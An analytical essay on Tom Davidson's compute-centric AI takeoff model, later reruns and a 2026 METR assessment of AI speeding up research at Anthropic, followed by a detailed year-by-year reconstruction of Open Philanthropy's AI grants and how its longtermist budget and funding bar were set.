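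The *Description of the Full Takeoff Model* sets out three of these functions, one each for goods and services, hardware research and software research. Each combines machinery, human labour and AI computation. At every step, a larger training run lets AI automate more tasks. This speeds up research and economic growth, which makes the next training run larger. Epoch AI's *An Interactive Model of AI Takeoff Speeds* describes a website where readers can change the inputs and see the effects.

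A simple example of how the feedback shortens takeoff has four orders of magnitude, each of which would take two years without the feedback. AI can automate 20% of tasks at the start of the first, 40% at the start of the second, 60% at the start of the third and 80% at the start of the fourth. The example uses the smallest increase the formula gives and applies it to all progress.

| Step across the gap | Share automated at the start | Speed-up | Years needed |
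|---|---|---|---|
| First order of magnitude | 20% | 1.25 times | 1.6 |
| Second | 40% | 1.67 times | 1.2 |
| Third | 60% | 2.5 times | 0.8 |
| Fourth | 80% | 5 times | 0.4 |

The total is four years instead of eight, and the last step takes less than five months. The example is too simple, since automating research doesn't raise spending on chips by the same factor and harder problems use up some of the gain. In Davidson's full model, bottlenecks lengthen the eight years to about 12, and automation then shortens the total to five.

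### The range of results

Davidson and Epoch AI ran the model 10,000 times with different combinations of inputs. The table gives the resulting dates and takeoff lengths, along with Davidson's view after allowing for what the model leaves out. Each column is summarized separately, so an early date and a short takeoff in the same row don't describe a single scenario. The simulated takeoff lengths come only from runs that reached full automation before 2100.

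| Percentile | Year AI could do all cognitive tasks | Simulated years from 20% to 100% | Davidson's own view of those years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2029 | 0.8 | 0.3 |
| 20% | 2032 | 1.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2043 | 2.9 | 3 |
| 80% | 2070 | 7.6 | 10 |
| 90% | 2100 or later | 12.5 | 20 |

The simulated median is shorter than the five years from his best-guess inputs for two reasons. Low training requirements leave no room for a large gap, so the median gap in the simulations was only 3.3 orders of magnitude. The simulations also allowed for AI research being easier to automate than the rest of the economy. The website's description gives slightly different medians, 2045 and 3.6 years.

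When Davidson varied one input at a time, the training requirement had the most influence on takeoff length, followed by the size of the gap, how much research suffers when many people work in parallel, and the returns to software research. When he reran the simulations with a median requirement of about 10^31 FLOP instead of 10^36, the median date moved to 2033 and takeoff shortened to 1.7 years. A lower requirement leaves a smaller gap. It also means developers are still using a small share of the world's chips when takeoff begins, so they can cross much of the gap by using more chips.

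The three-year median therefore depends on an input that Davidson took largely from Cotra's biological anchors. A reader who rejects those anchors can still accept that partial automation speeds up research, but has no particular reason to accept that estimate.

### Why the date moved from 2053 to 2043

According to Davidson, Cotra's framework gave a median date of 2053. His own model used the same basic distribution of training requirements and gave 2043, even though his target was harder to reach.

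Most of the difference came from feedback, in which AI speeds up its own development. In Cotra's projection, progress in algorithms and chip prices didn't speed up as AI improved, while in Davidson's model, AI systems well short of full automation still improve software, design chips and increase the money available for training. He estimated that this feedback accounted for about six years of the difference, and faster growth in the largest training budgets for about two.

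Davidson also let developers make up for less computation in training by using more when running a model. OpenAI had found that generating 100 answers to a maths problem and picking the best one helped as much as making the model 30 times larger. A developer that uses 10^36 effective FLOP in four months has enough hardware for about 10^29 FLOP per second. If one AI worker needs 10^16 FLOP per second, the same hardware can run ten trillion of them. Davidson thought that using this surplus could bring full automation forward by about five years. He anticipated the objection of critics who later faulted Cotra's framework for counting only training computation. These effects come from separate comparisons, and other features of the model delay the date, so they don't add up to exactly ten years.

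The feedback also makes late dates harder to defend. The table compares the two models at three training requirements.

| Training requirement | Gap, in orders of magnitude | Cotra's framework | Davidson's model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^33 FLOP | 3 | 2043 | 2038 |
| 10^36 FLOP | 4 | 2050 | 2044 |
| 10^39 FLOP | 6 | 2062 | 2050 |

Making the compute requirement a million times larger delays Cotra's date by 19 years but Davidson's by only 12. Even if full automation is extremely difficult, much weaker systems might earn trillions of dollars and accelerate the research needed to reach it.

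For a fixed training requirement, a wider gap makes takeoff slower but brings full automation closer, because useful AI arrives sooner and has longer to help. A funder who expects a slow takeoff therefore can't assume there is more time overall.

### Bottlenecks and other objections

An AI company might have millions of artificial researchers and still lack the computing power to test their ideas. Davidson included this limit in his formula for software research, where computing power for experiments plays the role that machinery plays in a factory. For hardware, he considered a case in which AI did all the cognitive work, in unlimited quantities, but nobody built more equipment. Research would then speed up about 100-fold and world output would rise about sixfold. He called his estimate of these bottlenecks a "wild guess".

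The limit matters most after full automation, when better software lets the same chips run more AI researchers. With r at 1.25, each doubling of software needs 1.74 times as much research as the last, but twice as many AI researchers are available to do it. If they get twice as much done, the doubling takes 13% less time than the previous one, and progress keeps accelerating without new chips. If duplicated effort or a shortage of experiments limits them to 1.5 times as much, the doubling takes 16% longer, and the acceleration fades.

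Davidson thought acceleration was more likely than not to continue. Even with these obstacles, he expected less than a year between AI that matches human professionals at almost everything and AI that greatly surpasses them. He later studied the question at Forethought, where he and Daniel Eth argued in 2025 that software progress could plausibly keep accelerating even if the number of chips stayed fixed.

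Tasks that resist automation could also slow takeoff. Many jobs contain some work that machine learning could do, but few consist entirely of such work. The CES formula already slows growth while people still do part of the work, but the size of this effect depends on ρ, for which Davidson had little evidence. He also pointed out that takeoff could be faster if jobs are hard to split up. AI would then have little economic effect until it could take over whole jobs, and by that point it would be close to taking over all of them.

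The history of games more directly supports the view that takeoff will be slow. In chess, Go and draughts, programs took decades to go from the level of weak human players to that of the best. Davidson replied that investment had grown more slowly, that the programs used older methods and that AI wasn't speeding up the research. The range relevant to his question was also narrower, since professionals differ less from one another than from amateurs. He still considered this a very important subject for further study.

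The model also leaves out training data and delays in putting AI to work. The supply of high-quality data doesn't double every one to three years as computing resources do. Davidson thought a shortage could slow takeoff, while a supply that was easy to expand could speed it up. Delays should be shorter in AI research than elsewhere because there are no customers to win over and fewer rules to follow. For reasons like these, he expected takeoff to last about 30% longer than it did in the simulations. But he also raised the probability of a takeoff lasting less than a year by about ten percentage points, mostly because AI capabilities might jump suddenly.

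These replies make the feedback plausible but don't establish how strong it is. The model specifies in detail how its parts interact, but several of its most important numbers are guesses that more simulations can't improve.

### The 2025 rerun

Crox's 2025 update of the model moved its date from the 2040 given by its default settings to 2030. In *What Happened With Bio Anchors?*, Alexander credits this to Epoch AI's higher growth rates for effective compute, but those rates alone moved the date only to late 2034, about half of the change.

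The rest came from a lower training requirement. Crox judged that the best AI systems of late 2024 could automate between 1% and 10% of the tasks in AI research, with 2.5% as his central estimate. He based this partly on METR tests in which the systems scored about as well as human researchers given four hours. In Davidson's model, going from 1% to 100% takes six orders of magnitude more effective training compute. Crox estimated that the 2024 systems were trained with about 10^27 effective FLOP, and calculated that full automation would need about 2 × 10^32, nearly four orders of magnitude less than Davidson had assumed. With both changes, the model reached full automation in late 2028. Crox's cautious scenario gave 2035, his aggressive one 2026, and his mean was 2030.

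The higher growth rates were measured, while the 2.5% is a judgment based on short, well-defined tasks. If effective compute keeps growing about tenfold a year, correcting an error in the 2.5% would delay the date by only two years even if it raised the requirement 100-fold.

Davidson had already warned that the date depended on how fast algorithms were assumed to improve. Most measurements in particular fields showed their efficiency doubling every one or two years, but he followed Cotra in assuming two and a half years for the kind of AI he was modelling. He wrote that assuming faster doubling would bring the date forward by two to five years. Crox's new growth rates, which also covered spending and hardware, brought it forward by almost six.

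Economic growth fits the 2030 date less well. In Davidson's simulations, world output was typically doubling every 8.4 years, or growing more than 8% a year, five years before full automation. Actual growth in 2025 was far slower. Davidson had said that the model's growth figures were too high because it ignores delays in adopting AI, so the mismatch is stronger evidence against how it models the economy than against how it models AI research.

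### How far AI is speeding up research at Anthropic

In November 2026, METR published evidence on the research feedback itself in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*. METR's staff had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data on benchmark results, computing and staffing, and had interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI and were confident that faster growth in training compute didn't explain it.

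The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 times when models from other companies are included, according to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026). One explanation for the lower figure, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), is that the benchmarks scored Anthropic's earlier models too low, which would make its recent progress look faster than it was. Another is that Anthropic tunes its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

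Davidson's formula offers a rough way to interpret the doubling. Research output doubles when AI automates half the tasks and only keeps pace with people, or when it automates about a fifth and can do unlimited work on them. Crox's central scenario had AI able to automate at least 20% of AI research by the end of 2026, which is broadly consistent with the doubling. The comparison is loose because METR measured improvement in models at a single company, and that improvement also depends on computing power. The comparison also concerns AI research, which Davidson expected AI to automate before the rest of the economy, so it doesn't show that AI can do 20% of all cognitive work.

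Cotra (2026), who now works at METR but didn't take part in the assessment, discusses its implications in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She writes that if the acceleration compounds, a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. She also concludes that Anthropic had already passed a threshold in its own safety policy that is met when AI makes progress twice as fast as the best sustained rate before AI contributed much. A few days earlier, Anthropic wrote in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

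Whether the acceleration will compound depends on whether additional AI researchers can outpace the increasing difficulty of the problems. METR saw no bottleneck or strong diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration, but Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks. Outsiders therefore have good evidence that the feedback exists, but much less about whether it will keep strengthening. The finding also surprised people who follow the subject closely, such as the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt, who had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026.

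### When the argument could have reached the grantmakers

Davidson's first public version came out in early 2023, soon after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. He announced it as a draft in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, a post focused on lessons he thought would hold even if readers rejected the framework. It was still a draft in March, when he presented it to GovAI, an AI governance research group (GovAI, *Tom Davidson on What a Compute-centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*). Open Philanthropy published the finished version on June 27, 2023.

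People inside the organisation knew the central idea earlier. Cotra's August 2022 update already relied partly on the same feedback loop. Davidson credits the researcher Carl Shulman with introducing many of the core ideas, and thanks Karnofsky, Cotra and Muehlhauser for comments on the report. Karnofsky ran the longtermist portfolio, so at least one person who controlled funding engaged with the work, but the acknowledgements don't show whether he did so in 2022.

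In the autumn, Open Philanthropy decided to reconsider how it divided money between its two portfolios. This was the most important budget decision that Davidson's takeoff model could have informed that year. Berger gives two reasons for it in *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023*. The longtermist programmes had matured enough to use more money, and the organisation's available assets had lost almost half their value during the year, which made the trade-off between the portfolios more direct. He lists the model among the organisation's recent research but doesn't connect it with the decision, and neither of his reasons depends on how long Davidson expected takeoff to last.

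## What the AI grants did, year by year

Open Philanthropy's public grants database lists each grant's recipient, amount, date and focus area. It records roughly $335 million for work on the risks of advanced AI between 2015 and 2023, about 12% of all the money recorded. The yearly totals vary widely because in some years Open Philanthropy committed several years of funding to one organisation.

The largest recipients included OpenAI and two university centres. The Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI) at Berkeley does technical safety research, and the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown advises governments on technology policy. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to align AI systems with human intentions, became one of the largest recipients in 2021.

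| Year | AI grants, $ million | Some of the largest, $ million | Main report made public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015 | about 1 | Future of Life Institute, 1.2 | |
| 2016 | about 7 | CHAI, 5.5 | |
| 2017 | 35–55 | OpenAI, 30 | |
| 2018 | under 30 | | |
| 2019 | 55–85 | CSET, 55 | |
| 2020 | under 35 | | Cotra on timelines |
| 2021 | 55–85 | CHAI, 12.0; Redwood, 9.4 | Carlsmith on power-seeking AI |
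| 2022 | 72 | Deep learning alignment projects, 14.5; MIT, 13.3; Redwood, 10.7 | |
| 2023 | 46 | | Davidson on takeoff |

The totals for 2022 and 2023 are direct counts. The database lists 47 AI grants dated 2022, which add up to $72 million. The 2023 total comes from *An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, a survey of funders last updated in January 2025. For the early years, Longterm Wiki's *Future of Life Institute — Artificial Intelligence Risk Reduction*, a copy of an early grant record, gives $1.2 million in August 2015. Lifeboat Foundation's *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) puts the running total at about $7.5 million by that October.

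The ranges for 2017 to 2021 are estimates in 2020 dollars, based on *Open Philanthropy's AI grants*, a statistical analysis that its author did as a work trial for Epoch AI. The author fitted a straight line to the seven yearly totals from 2015 to 2021 and found a rise of $9.3 million a year. Extended forward with inflation, the line reaches $105 million in 2025 and $170 million in 2030. Those projections imply an average of about $31 million a year for 2015 to 2021, or $216 million in all. The fit is loose, with a typical year about $26 million above or below the line.

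Only some combinations of yearly totals have that sum, slope and scatter and also leave room for OpenAI's grant in 2017 and CSET's in 2019. One other combination would fit, with over $80 million in 2020 and only about $30 million in 2021. But in his review of 2020, Karnofsky mentions continued support for existing centres, a class of AI fellows and some research grants, and gives no sign of a record year. As a check, adding the counts for 2022 and 2023 to the reconstructed totals gives $334 million, compared with $336 million in the funding survey.

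### Problems with the record

The database dates a grant by when Open Philanthropy committed the money, which may be years before the recipient spends it. CSET's $55 million was for five years and OpenAI's $30 million was for three. Spreading these two grants evenly over their terms would lower the 2017 total by $20 million and the 2019 total by $34 million, and would add $10 million to 2018 and $11 million to each year from 2020 to 2023. This would remove most of the swings before 2021.

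The annual reviews don't always date grants to the same year as the grants database. Karnofsky counted CSET's grant in the review of 2018, although the database dates it to January 2019. Karnofsky and Berger listed a major grant to the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) for research on trends in AI and computing among their achievements of 2021. This seems to be the $13.3 million grant that the database dates to March 2022.

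Such differences can change the apparent trend. Berger (2024), in *Our Progress in 2023 and Plans for 2024*, writes that grantmaking on global catastrophic risks increased more than sevenfold between 2019 and 2022. Open Philanthropy recommended just over $650 million in grants in 2022, including $350 million for GiveWell's recommended charities, so no more than about $300 million can have gone to catastrophic risks. If Berger is counting dollars, the 2019 figure was at most about $43 million, which is less than CSET's grant alone, so he must have left most of that grant out of 2019. By the database's dates, AI grants were about as large in 2019 as in 2022.

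Another problem is that some grants carry two focus areas on the website, "Longtermism" and the narrower "Potential Risks from Advanced AI", but the downloadable file used to keep only one. The download showed just three AI grants, so the regression had to use data from the website, which showed 107. In the discussion under *Historical EA funding data*, a 2022 tally of spending by funders connected with effective altruism, a reader calculated that Open Philanthropy had given only $1.8 million to AI so far that year, less than a tenth of what the Future Fund had given. The tally's compiler explained the labelling error and pointed to a grant of over $13 million that the reader had missed. The database now shows about $59 million for AI from January to August 2022.

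Open Philanthropy also publishes grants late and never publishes some of them. A commenter on *Historical EA funding data* (2025), an update of the same tally, suggested that the database was missing as much as half of that year's spending on catastrophic risks. Any recent fall in the totals could therefore be due to late reporting. Late reporting is less likely to affect the 2023 count, which dates from a year after the last of the grants, but unpublished grants could still make it too low. Open Philanthropy also sometimes revises old entries, as it did in April 2024 when it changed the amount of CHAI's 2021 grant.

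Open Philanthropy also funded AI-related work under other headings, which a narrow AI total leaves out. In 2022 its grants for longtermist community growth came to about $72 million, almost exactly as much as its AI grants. They included $4.5 million for Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong, and $2 million for BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI safety and other subjects. Not all of this money should count as AI spending, since it also paid for summer schools, a magazine and general university groups. But including part of it would put AI's share of the budget well above what the AI label shows. Community growth grants roughly tripled between 2021 and 2022, then fell in 2023 to about twice their 2021 level.

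### What the largest grants were for

In May 2016 Karnofsky warned that large AI grants might be a long way off. Ten months later, Open Philanthropy recommended by far its largest AI grant yet. According to Good Ventures' *OpenAI — General Support*, OpenAI would receive $10 million a year for three years, and Karnofsky would join its board and oversee its safety and governance work with one other board member. Open Philanthropy (2017) expected the main benefit to come from this partnership, especially the chance to help shape OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the money. Most of the high 2017 total for AI safety funding therefore went toward influence at one laboratory. MIRI received $3.75 million that October, according to Open Philanthropy's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute — General Support (2017)*.

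CSET's grant also backed a single institution, one that did not exist yet. The $55 million paid for its launch and first five years. *Our AI governance grantmaking so far*, which Open Philanthropy published in late 2020, cites CSET as an example of a grantee that gives governments better-informed advice on issues such as technological competition between great powers. According to the post, such work can help with transformative AI even if the people doing it have no interest in the subject.

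Open Philanthropy first funded CHAI in 2016, with $5.5 million to launch the centre under the AI researcher Stuart Russell. It was Open Philanthropy's biggest AI grant at the time. The 2021 renewal was $11,955,246 over five years, or about $2.4 million a year. *UC Berkeley — Center for Human-Compatible Artificial Intelligence (2021)*, Longterm Wiki's copy of Open Philanthropy's write-up, says that more money and a longer commitment would let CHAI expand its research and student training. The grant's investigator was Nick Beckstead, who had led the worldview investigations team in its first period. He knew the timelines research as well as anyone who made grants, so if any grant write-up were going to mention the reports, this was a likely one.

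Redwood Research was new when Open Philanthropy gave it $9.4 million in 2021. It received another $10.7 million in August 2022. Both reviews describe the purpose simply as research on aligning AI systems. Both grants were much larger than the early ones to CHAI, although Redwood had no university backing and almost no track record.

The largest AI entry of 2022, dated April, is $14.5 million for multiple grants rather than for one organisation. The grants followed a 2021 open call, in which Open Philanthropy invited researchers to propose alignment projects that work with deep learning systems, the large neural networks behind modern AI. Until then Open Philanthropy had found most of its grants through its own searches and contacts. The open call let it support many researchers without finding each of them first.

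The reports may have had some influence on Open Philanthropy's decision to fund this work, but the call could easily have happened without them. Anyone who took Cotra's forecast seriously had a good reason to study the safety of deep learning, but Karnofsky's 2016 case for the cause had already given a similar reason, and by 2021 nearly everyone in the field worked on deep learning.

### AI's share after the reports

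The AI programme's share of Open Philanthropy's money fell between the two years with direct counts. It should have grown after 2020 if the reports had persuaded Open Philanthropy to favour AI.

| Period | All grants | AI grants | AI's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2015–2021 | about $1.4 billion | about $216 million | 15% |
| 2022 | over $650 million | $72 million | 11% at most |
| 2023 | over $750 million | $46 million | 6% at most |

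The first row is the funding survey's total of $2.8 billion minus the amounts in the annual reviews for 2022 and 2023, so it is approximate. An error of a few percentage points wouldn't reverse the decline.

AI grants rose from under $35 million in 2020 to at least $55 million in 2021. Cotra's draft report had come out in September 2020, and Carlsmith's followed in spring 2021. This increase is the strongest evidence that the reports may have affected grantmaking, but similar jumps happened in 2017 and 2019, before any of the reports existed. In all three years, Open Philanthropy made large multi-year commitments. Some of the 2021 money went to existing grantees, including CHAI, whose renewal came five years after its first grant. Karnofsky and Berger put continued support for CSET and the Centre for the Governance of AI first among that year's AI grants.

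The first big expansion in grantmaking after the timelines report went mainly to global health. Total recommendations rose from over $200 million in 2020 to over $400 million in 2021, while the support that Open Philanthropy announced for GiveWell's recommendations rose from $100 million to $300 million, an increase about as large as that in the total. AI funding could also have grown, because the reviews give only round minimums and GiveWell had not yet directed all of its $300 million.

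Researchers Peter Favaloro and Saarthak Gupta built a model to estimate how much Open Philanthropy should spend on near-termist causes each year and how much it should save. Its inputs were how quickly grants get worse as a funder spends more in one year, how quickly opportunities disappear as the world improves, how fast other donors increase their giving, and the return on assets. Karnofsky wrote in a review that the model informed the decision to allocate $100 million to GiveWell's top charities in 2020. In the same review, he listed the AI timelines reports as relevant to future funding priorities but gave no amount for them.

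AI spending shows no sign of accelerating after 2021. Allowing for inflation, a straight line through the totals for 2015 to 2021 would reach about $71 million in 2022 and $82 million in 2023. The actual totals were $72 million and $46 million. The line is only weak evidence of a trend, because seven totals with no underlying trend would produce a slope this steep about one time in nine (p = 0.11). Still, if Open Philanthropy had just concluded that AI was more urgent, its AI spending would be expected to rise above the earlier trend, and in 2023 it fell far below.

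Biosecurity is a useful comparison because it was in the same longtermist portfolio as AI, but none of the three reports was about it. Sempere (2022), in *Some data on the stock of EA™ funding*, charted Open Philanthropy's catastrophic-risk grants by year and found that AI ranked first in most years and biosecurity second. AI already had this lead before the reports. If the reports had shifted money within the portfolio, AI should have pulled further ahead in 2021 and 2022, but funding in those years grew much more broadly, including for community growth.

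AI did pull ahead later. The 2025 tally's compiler concluded from a quick breakdown of Open Philanthropy's grants that AI had more money than in the previous five years, while other catastrophic risks had about the same. The funding survey also shows AI grants recovering to $63.6 million in 2024. If the reports affected AI's share, the effect took at least three years to show, and by then ChatGPT had been released and Open Philanthropy had changed its budgets for several other reasons. Berger writes that continued rapid advances in AI had raised his assessment of the problem's importance, and that some of his colleagues were less surprised because they already assumed a high probability of such breakthroughs.

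### New grantees and staff time

A different explanation is that Open Philanthropy already wanted to fund more AI work but lacked suitable grantees or people to assess them. If so, spending should have grown when new organisations appeared and when the team found ways to handle more grants.

In 2022, about $24 million, a third of the AI total, went to groups and programmes that had started since 2021: Redwood, the Center for AI Safety, the Alignment Research Center, Epoch AI, and MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers. There were 47 AI grants dated 2022, compared with an average of at most 15 a year between 2015 and 2021. The average grant was smaller, at about $1.5 million compared with $2 million, although the deep learning entry combines several projects. Making many smaller grants, often to new groups, takes a lot of work per dollar, and Berger later concluded that he had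 hired too slowly for it.

Open Philanthropy had given the same explanation for its governance grants before 2021. It said that yearly spending "fluctuates greatly" with available staff time and especially with the opportunities that turn up. Its list has 37 grants that were at least partly for AI governance, including two in 2019 and 17 in 2020. The dollar total fell between those two years, however, because one of the 2019 grants went to CSET.

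The number of grants rose to 17 when Karnofsky and his colleagues had the draft timelines reports. These grants funded a set of scholarships and work at think tanks such as the Center for a New American Security, the Wilson Center and the RAND Corporation. The drafts may have encouraged the increase, but the post attributes the fluctuations to staff time and opportunities, and its author had good reason to mention a change in outlook if there had been one.

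The post also explains that, for many policies, Open Philanthropy didn't know whether success would help or do harm, a problem that more staff wouldn't solve. Stricter regulation in America and Europe might reduce the danger, or it might move AI development to countries with lower safety standards. In the post's example, a $1 million grant has a 40% chance of producing 100 units of benefit and otherwise does nothing, for an expected benefit of 40 units. Adding a 20% chance of 100 units of harm cuts the expected benefit to 20 units and doubles the cost per unit. Evidence that transformative AI is coming sooner would make both the benefit and the harm more important, but it wouldn't show which to expect.

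A shortage of grantees can't be the whole explanation, because another funder was finding them. The survey estimates that the Future Fund gave about $32 million to AI safety between February and August 2022, while Open Philanthropy gave about $59 million in the first eight months of the year. By the middle of the year, the Future Fund had made 76 AI grants, some as small as $50,000 for six months of one person's research. A funder willing to decide quickly and accept less certain results could evidently find more projects. Open Philanthropy was limited by the number of projects that met its standards and that its staff had time to examine.

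The arrival of new organisations isn't fully independent of the reports either, since some of the people who founded or joined the groups of 2021 and 2022 had probably read them. The reports could therefore have increased spending without changing any grantmaker's mind. The grants record isn't enough to separate this effect from the effects of the community-building grants or of progress in AI.

The AI total fell by more than a third in 2023, and a shortage of grantees or staff also doesn't explain that drop. Berger estimates that the catastrophic-risk opportunities worth funding had been growing by about 50% a year, and Open Philanthropy was hiring. The more likely causes are a higher funding bar and the pause on new longtermist commitments, which Open Philanthropy lifted early in 2023.

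### The donors' wealth

Sempere compared Open Philanthropy's yearly grants with Bloomberg's estimates of Moskovitz's fortune, which dipped in 2019 and peaked in 2021, and saw little correlation between the fortune and either the total granted or its division between causes. If the value of Moskovitz and Tuna's assets had controlled the AI budget, the programmes should have grown and shrunk together.

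The estimates of wealth are uncertain. Karnofsky had written that public figures were substantially too low, partly because they leave out money already in foundations. Moskovitz replied to Sempere's post that Bloomberg's figure looked close apart from about $3 billion in foundation assets, while Forbes's was about half of Bloomberg's. If the estimates were too high or too low, it wouldn't matter much for the comparison as long as they rose and fell at the right times.

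The events of 2022 are a better test. The available assets lost about half their value, but total recommendations rose from roughly $400 million to over $650 million. Over four fifths of the year's AI money was in grants dated before September, by which time markets had been falling for months. The losses did change some plans. Berger reports that Open Philanthropy had tentatively planned to give GiveWell's charities $500 million and cut this to $350 million mid-year. Even after the cut, they got more than in 2021. In 2023 the assets recovered half their losses and total giving rose again, while AI grants fell.

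Grants may follow wealth with a delay. At the start of 2022, after asset values had peaked, Open Philanthropy planned to double its giving that year and triple it by 2025, so those high values probably contributed to the expansion. But wealth would explain total giving better than AI's share of it. Through 2022, about 30% of Open Philanthropy's money went to longtermist work of all kinds, a share limited mainly by the supply of good grants, according to Berger.

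### References to the reports in grant write-ups

The public write-ups for the main AI grants very rarely use a forecast or a risk estimate to justify the amount. Such reasoning could show the reports' influence more directly than the grant totals do.

The OpenAI grant predates all three reports, and its write-up refers readers to Open Philanthropy's blog posts on AI for the general case. CHAI's 2021 renewal came after Cotra's draft, but the renewal's write-up gives no date for transformative AI and no probability of catastrophe. The annual reviews describe only the subjects of the grants to Redwood and the deep learning projects.

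The governance post of late 2020 does not use Cotra's new forecast, although it explains a whole programme and was written within a few months of her draft. It mentions Cotra only to credit her with the wording of a definition. It cites Karnofsky's 2016 post on the philanthropic opportunity to explain the reasons behind the programme. On timing, it refers only to AI capabilities that people will use "in the coming decades".

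The clearest reference to this kind of research is in a smaller grant. Longterm Wiki's *Epoch — AI Worldview Investigations* records $188,558 for Epoch AI to do its own "worldview investigations", following $1.96 million in general support in June 2022. MIT's $13.3 million likewise paid for research on the computing trends that the timelines forecast depends on. In these cases the reports' questions shaped what Open Philanthropy funded, but the money went to more forecasting and background research rather than to safety work that a forecast had shown to be urgent.

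The lack of mentions elsewhere is only weak evidence against the reports' influence. Most write-ups are a few sentences long, and an investigator choosing between two AI safety groups doesn't need to argue that AI matters. A belief about timelines would have its effect earlier, when Open Philanthropy set the programme's size and the standard its grants had to meet.

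## How the longtermist budget and funding bar were set

A belief about AI can change a funder's spending before anyone assesses a particular grant. The amount that Open Philanthropy spent on AI in a year was, in effect, the product of four quantities:

AI spending = available capital × longtermist share of capital × share of that capital spent each year × AI's share of the spending

Markets largely determine how much capital Open Philanthropy has, but a change of mind about AI could lead it to move capital from global health to the longtermist portfolio, spend the longtermist capital over fewer years, or rank AI grants ahead of biosecurity and community growth. For example, if it has $10 billion, reserves 40% for longtermist work, spends 8% of that each year and gives half of the spending to AI, the AI budget is $160 million a year. That budget rises to $240 million if the longtermist share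 rises to 60%, if the yearly spending rate rises to 12%, or if AI gets three quarters of the spending.

Moving money to AI from other work and spending the AI budget faster depend on different beliefs. A higher estimate of the risk from AI supports moving money from other work, whenever the danger comes. Spending faster takes money from the AI programme's later years, so it makes sense only if grants made now will do more good than later ones. Timelines affect the decision to spend faster most directly.

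### From a time horizon to a yearly budget

Suppose a fund earns a real return r (the return after inflation) and pays out the same real amount every year until it runs out after T years. The yearly payment, as a share of the starting capital, is:

r / (1 − (1 + r)^−T)

Lenders use the same formula to calculate mortgage repayments. The table assumes a 5% real return and, for illustration, a $4 billion longtermist fund.

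| Years until the money runs out | Share of starting capital spent each year | Yearly budget from $4 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 23% | $924 million |
| 10 | 13% | $518 million |
| 20 | 8% | $321 million |
| 50 | 5.5% | $219 million |
| Never | 5% | $200 million |

Shortening the horizon from 50 years to 20 raises the yearly budget by 46%, and shortening it again to 10 years adds another 61%. Budgets are similar across long horizons because most of the money spent comes from investment returns. A funder that moves its expected date for transformative AI from 2070 to 2045 therefore has little reason to change its budget because of the shorter horizon, but a move from 2040 to 2030 could justify a large increase.

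### The pace of longtermist giving before 2022

Open Philanthropy had not published a spending schedule of this kind for its longtermist grants. According to Karnofsky, the model behind its $100 million for GiveWell's charities in 2020 covered only near-termist causes. That decision also took account of GiveWell's wish to grow gradually, since GiveWell expected to find more cost-effective programmes in later years. The supply of good grants had been the main limit on longtermist spending, so deciding how fast to spend the capital was less pressing.

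In a question-and-answer session on the Effective Altruism Forum in February 2021, Kokotajlo asked whether it would matter much if he could persuade everyone to move their median AI timeline from 2050 to 2032. Cotra, who worked at Open Philanthropy, replied that it would affect the organisation's priorities (Cotra 2021, *AMA*). She added that Open Philanthropy was trying projects that could convince it of much earlier dates than those in her report.

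At the time, Cotra was also trying to estimate how much existential risk the "last long-termist dollar" could remove. A reliable estimate would have provided a value-based bar for longtermist grants. In an interview published shortly before, she had given a deliberately conservative figure of about $200 trillion per world saved, based on research to speed up the response to new pathogens. With eight billion people alive, that is $25,000 per life, not counting future generations. She thought AI work was more cost-effective. Her figure suggested that a very large longtermist budget would still have worthwhile uses, but a bar that low would have excluded few AI grants.

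### The pause and the new bar

FTX's Future Fund had supported some of the same organisations as Open Philanthropy, and when FTX collapsed in November 2022, many of the fund's grantees needed another funder. In response, Karnofsky announced that Open Philanthropy would pause most new commitments on AI, biosecurity and longtermist community growth while it worked out how far to raise its funding bar. Urgent grants that seemed very likely to pass, especially small ones, could still go ahead. His other reasons for a higher bar were also financial or practical rather than a new view about AI. The fall in the share price of Meta, Facebook's parent company, had reduced the available capital, the longtermist community was growing, and Open Philanthropy's own spending was rising.

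Berger recalls that FTX's huge commitments, before they disappeared, made resources look abundant and led Open Philanthropy to lower its bar. One grant from that period helped buy Wytham Abbey, an event venue in Oxford. The grant would not have met the later bar, and Open Philanthropy eventually asked the grantee to sell the building. Berger didn't think that falling below the later bar made the grant a mistake, because if all of a funder's grants still look good after its expected funding halves, it had probably been too cautious before. He regretted the grant because of the damage to other people's reputations.

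The pause ended around the turn of the year. In *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"*, Karnofsky (2023) describes how he and his colleagues chose the new bar. They started by ranking nearly all the longtermist grants that Open Philanthropy had made in the previous 18 months, along with some made by funders associated with FTX. If they could make only one of any two grants, the one they would choose was supposed to rank higher. They split some grants into slices, because the first $1 million for a project might do much more good than the next. Each team lead ranked that team's grants, and Karnofsky merged the lists, mostly deferring to the leads but adding some judgments of his own.

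Next, they estimated how much they could spend each year if the longtermist capital was to last between 20 and 50 years. Karnofsky assumed that 30% to 50% of Open Philanthropy's total capital was longtermist, an assumption he considered conservative. They then divided the ranked grants into tiers and compared the cost of funding everything down to each tier. With what he calls "a heavy dose of intuition", they agreed to fund everything in the top four tiers. Grants in the fifth tier could also qualify under some conditions, such as taking little time to investigate.

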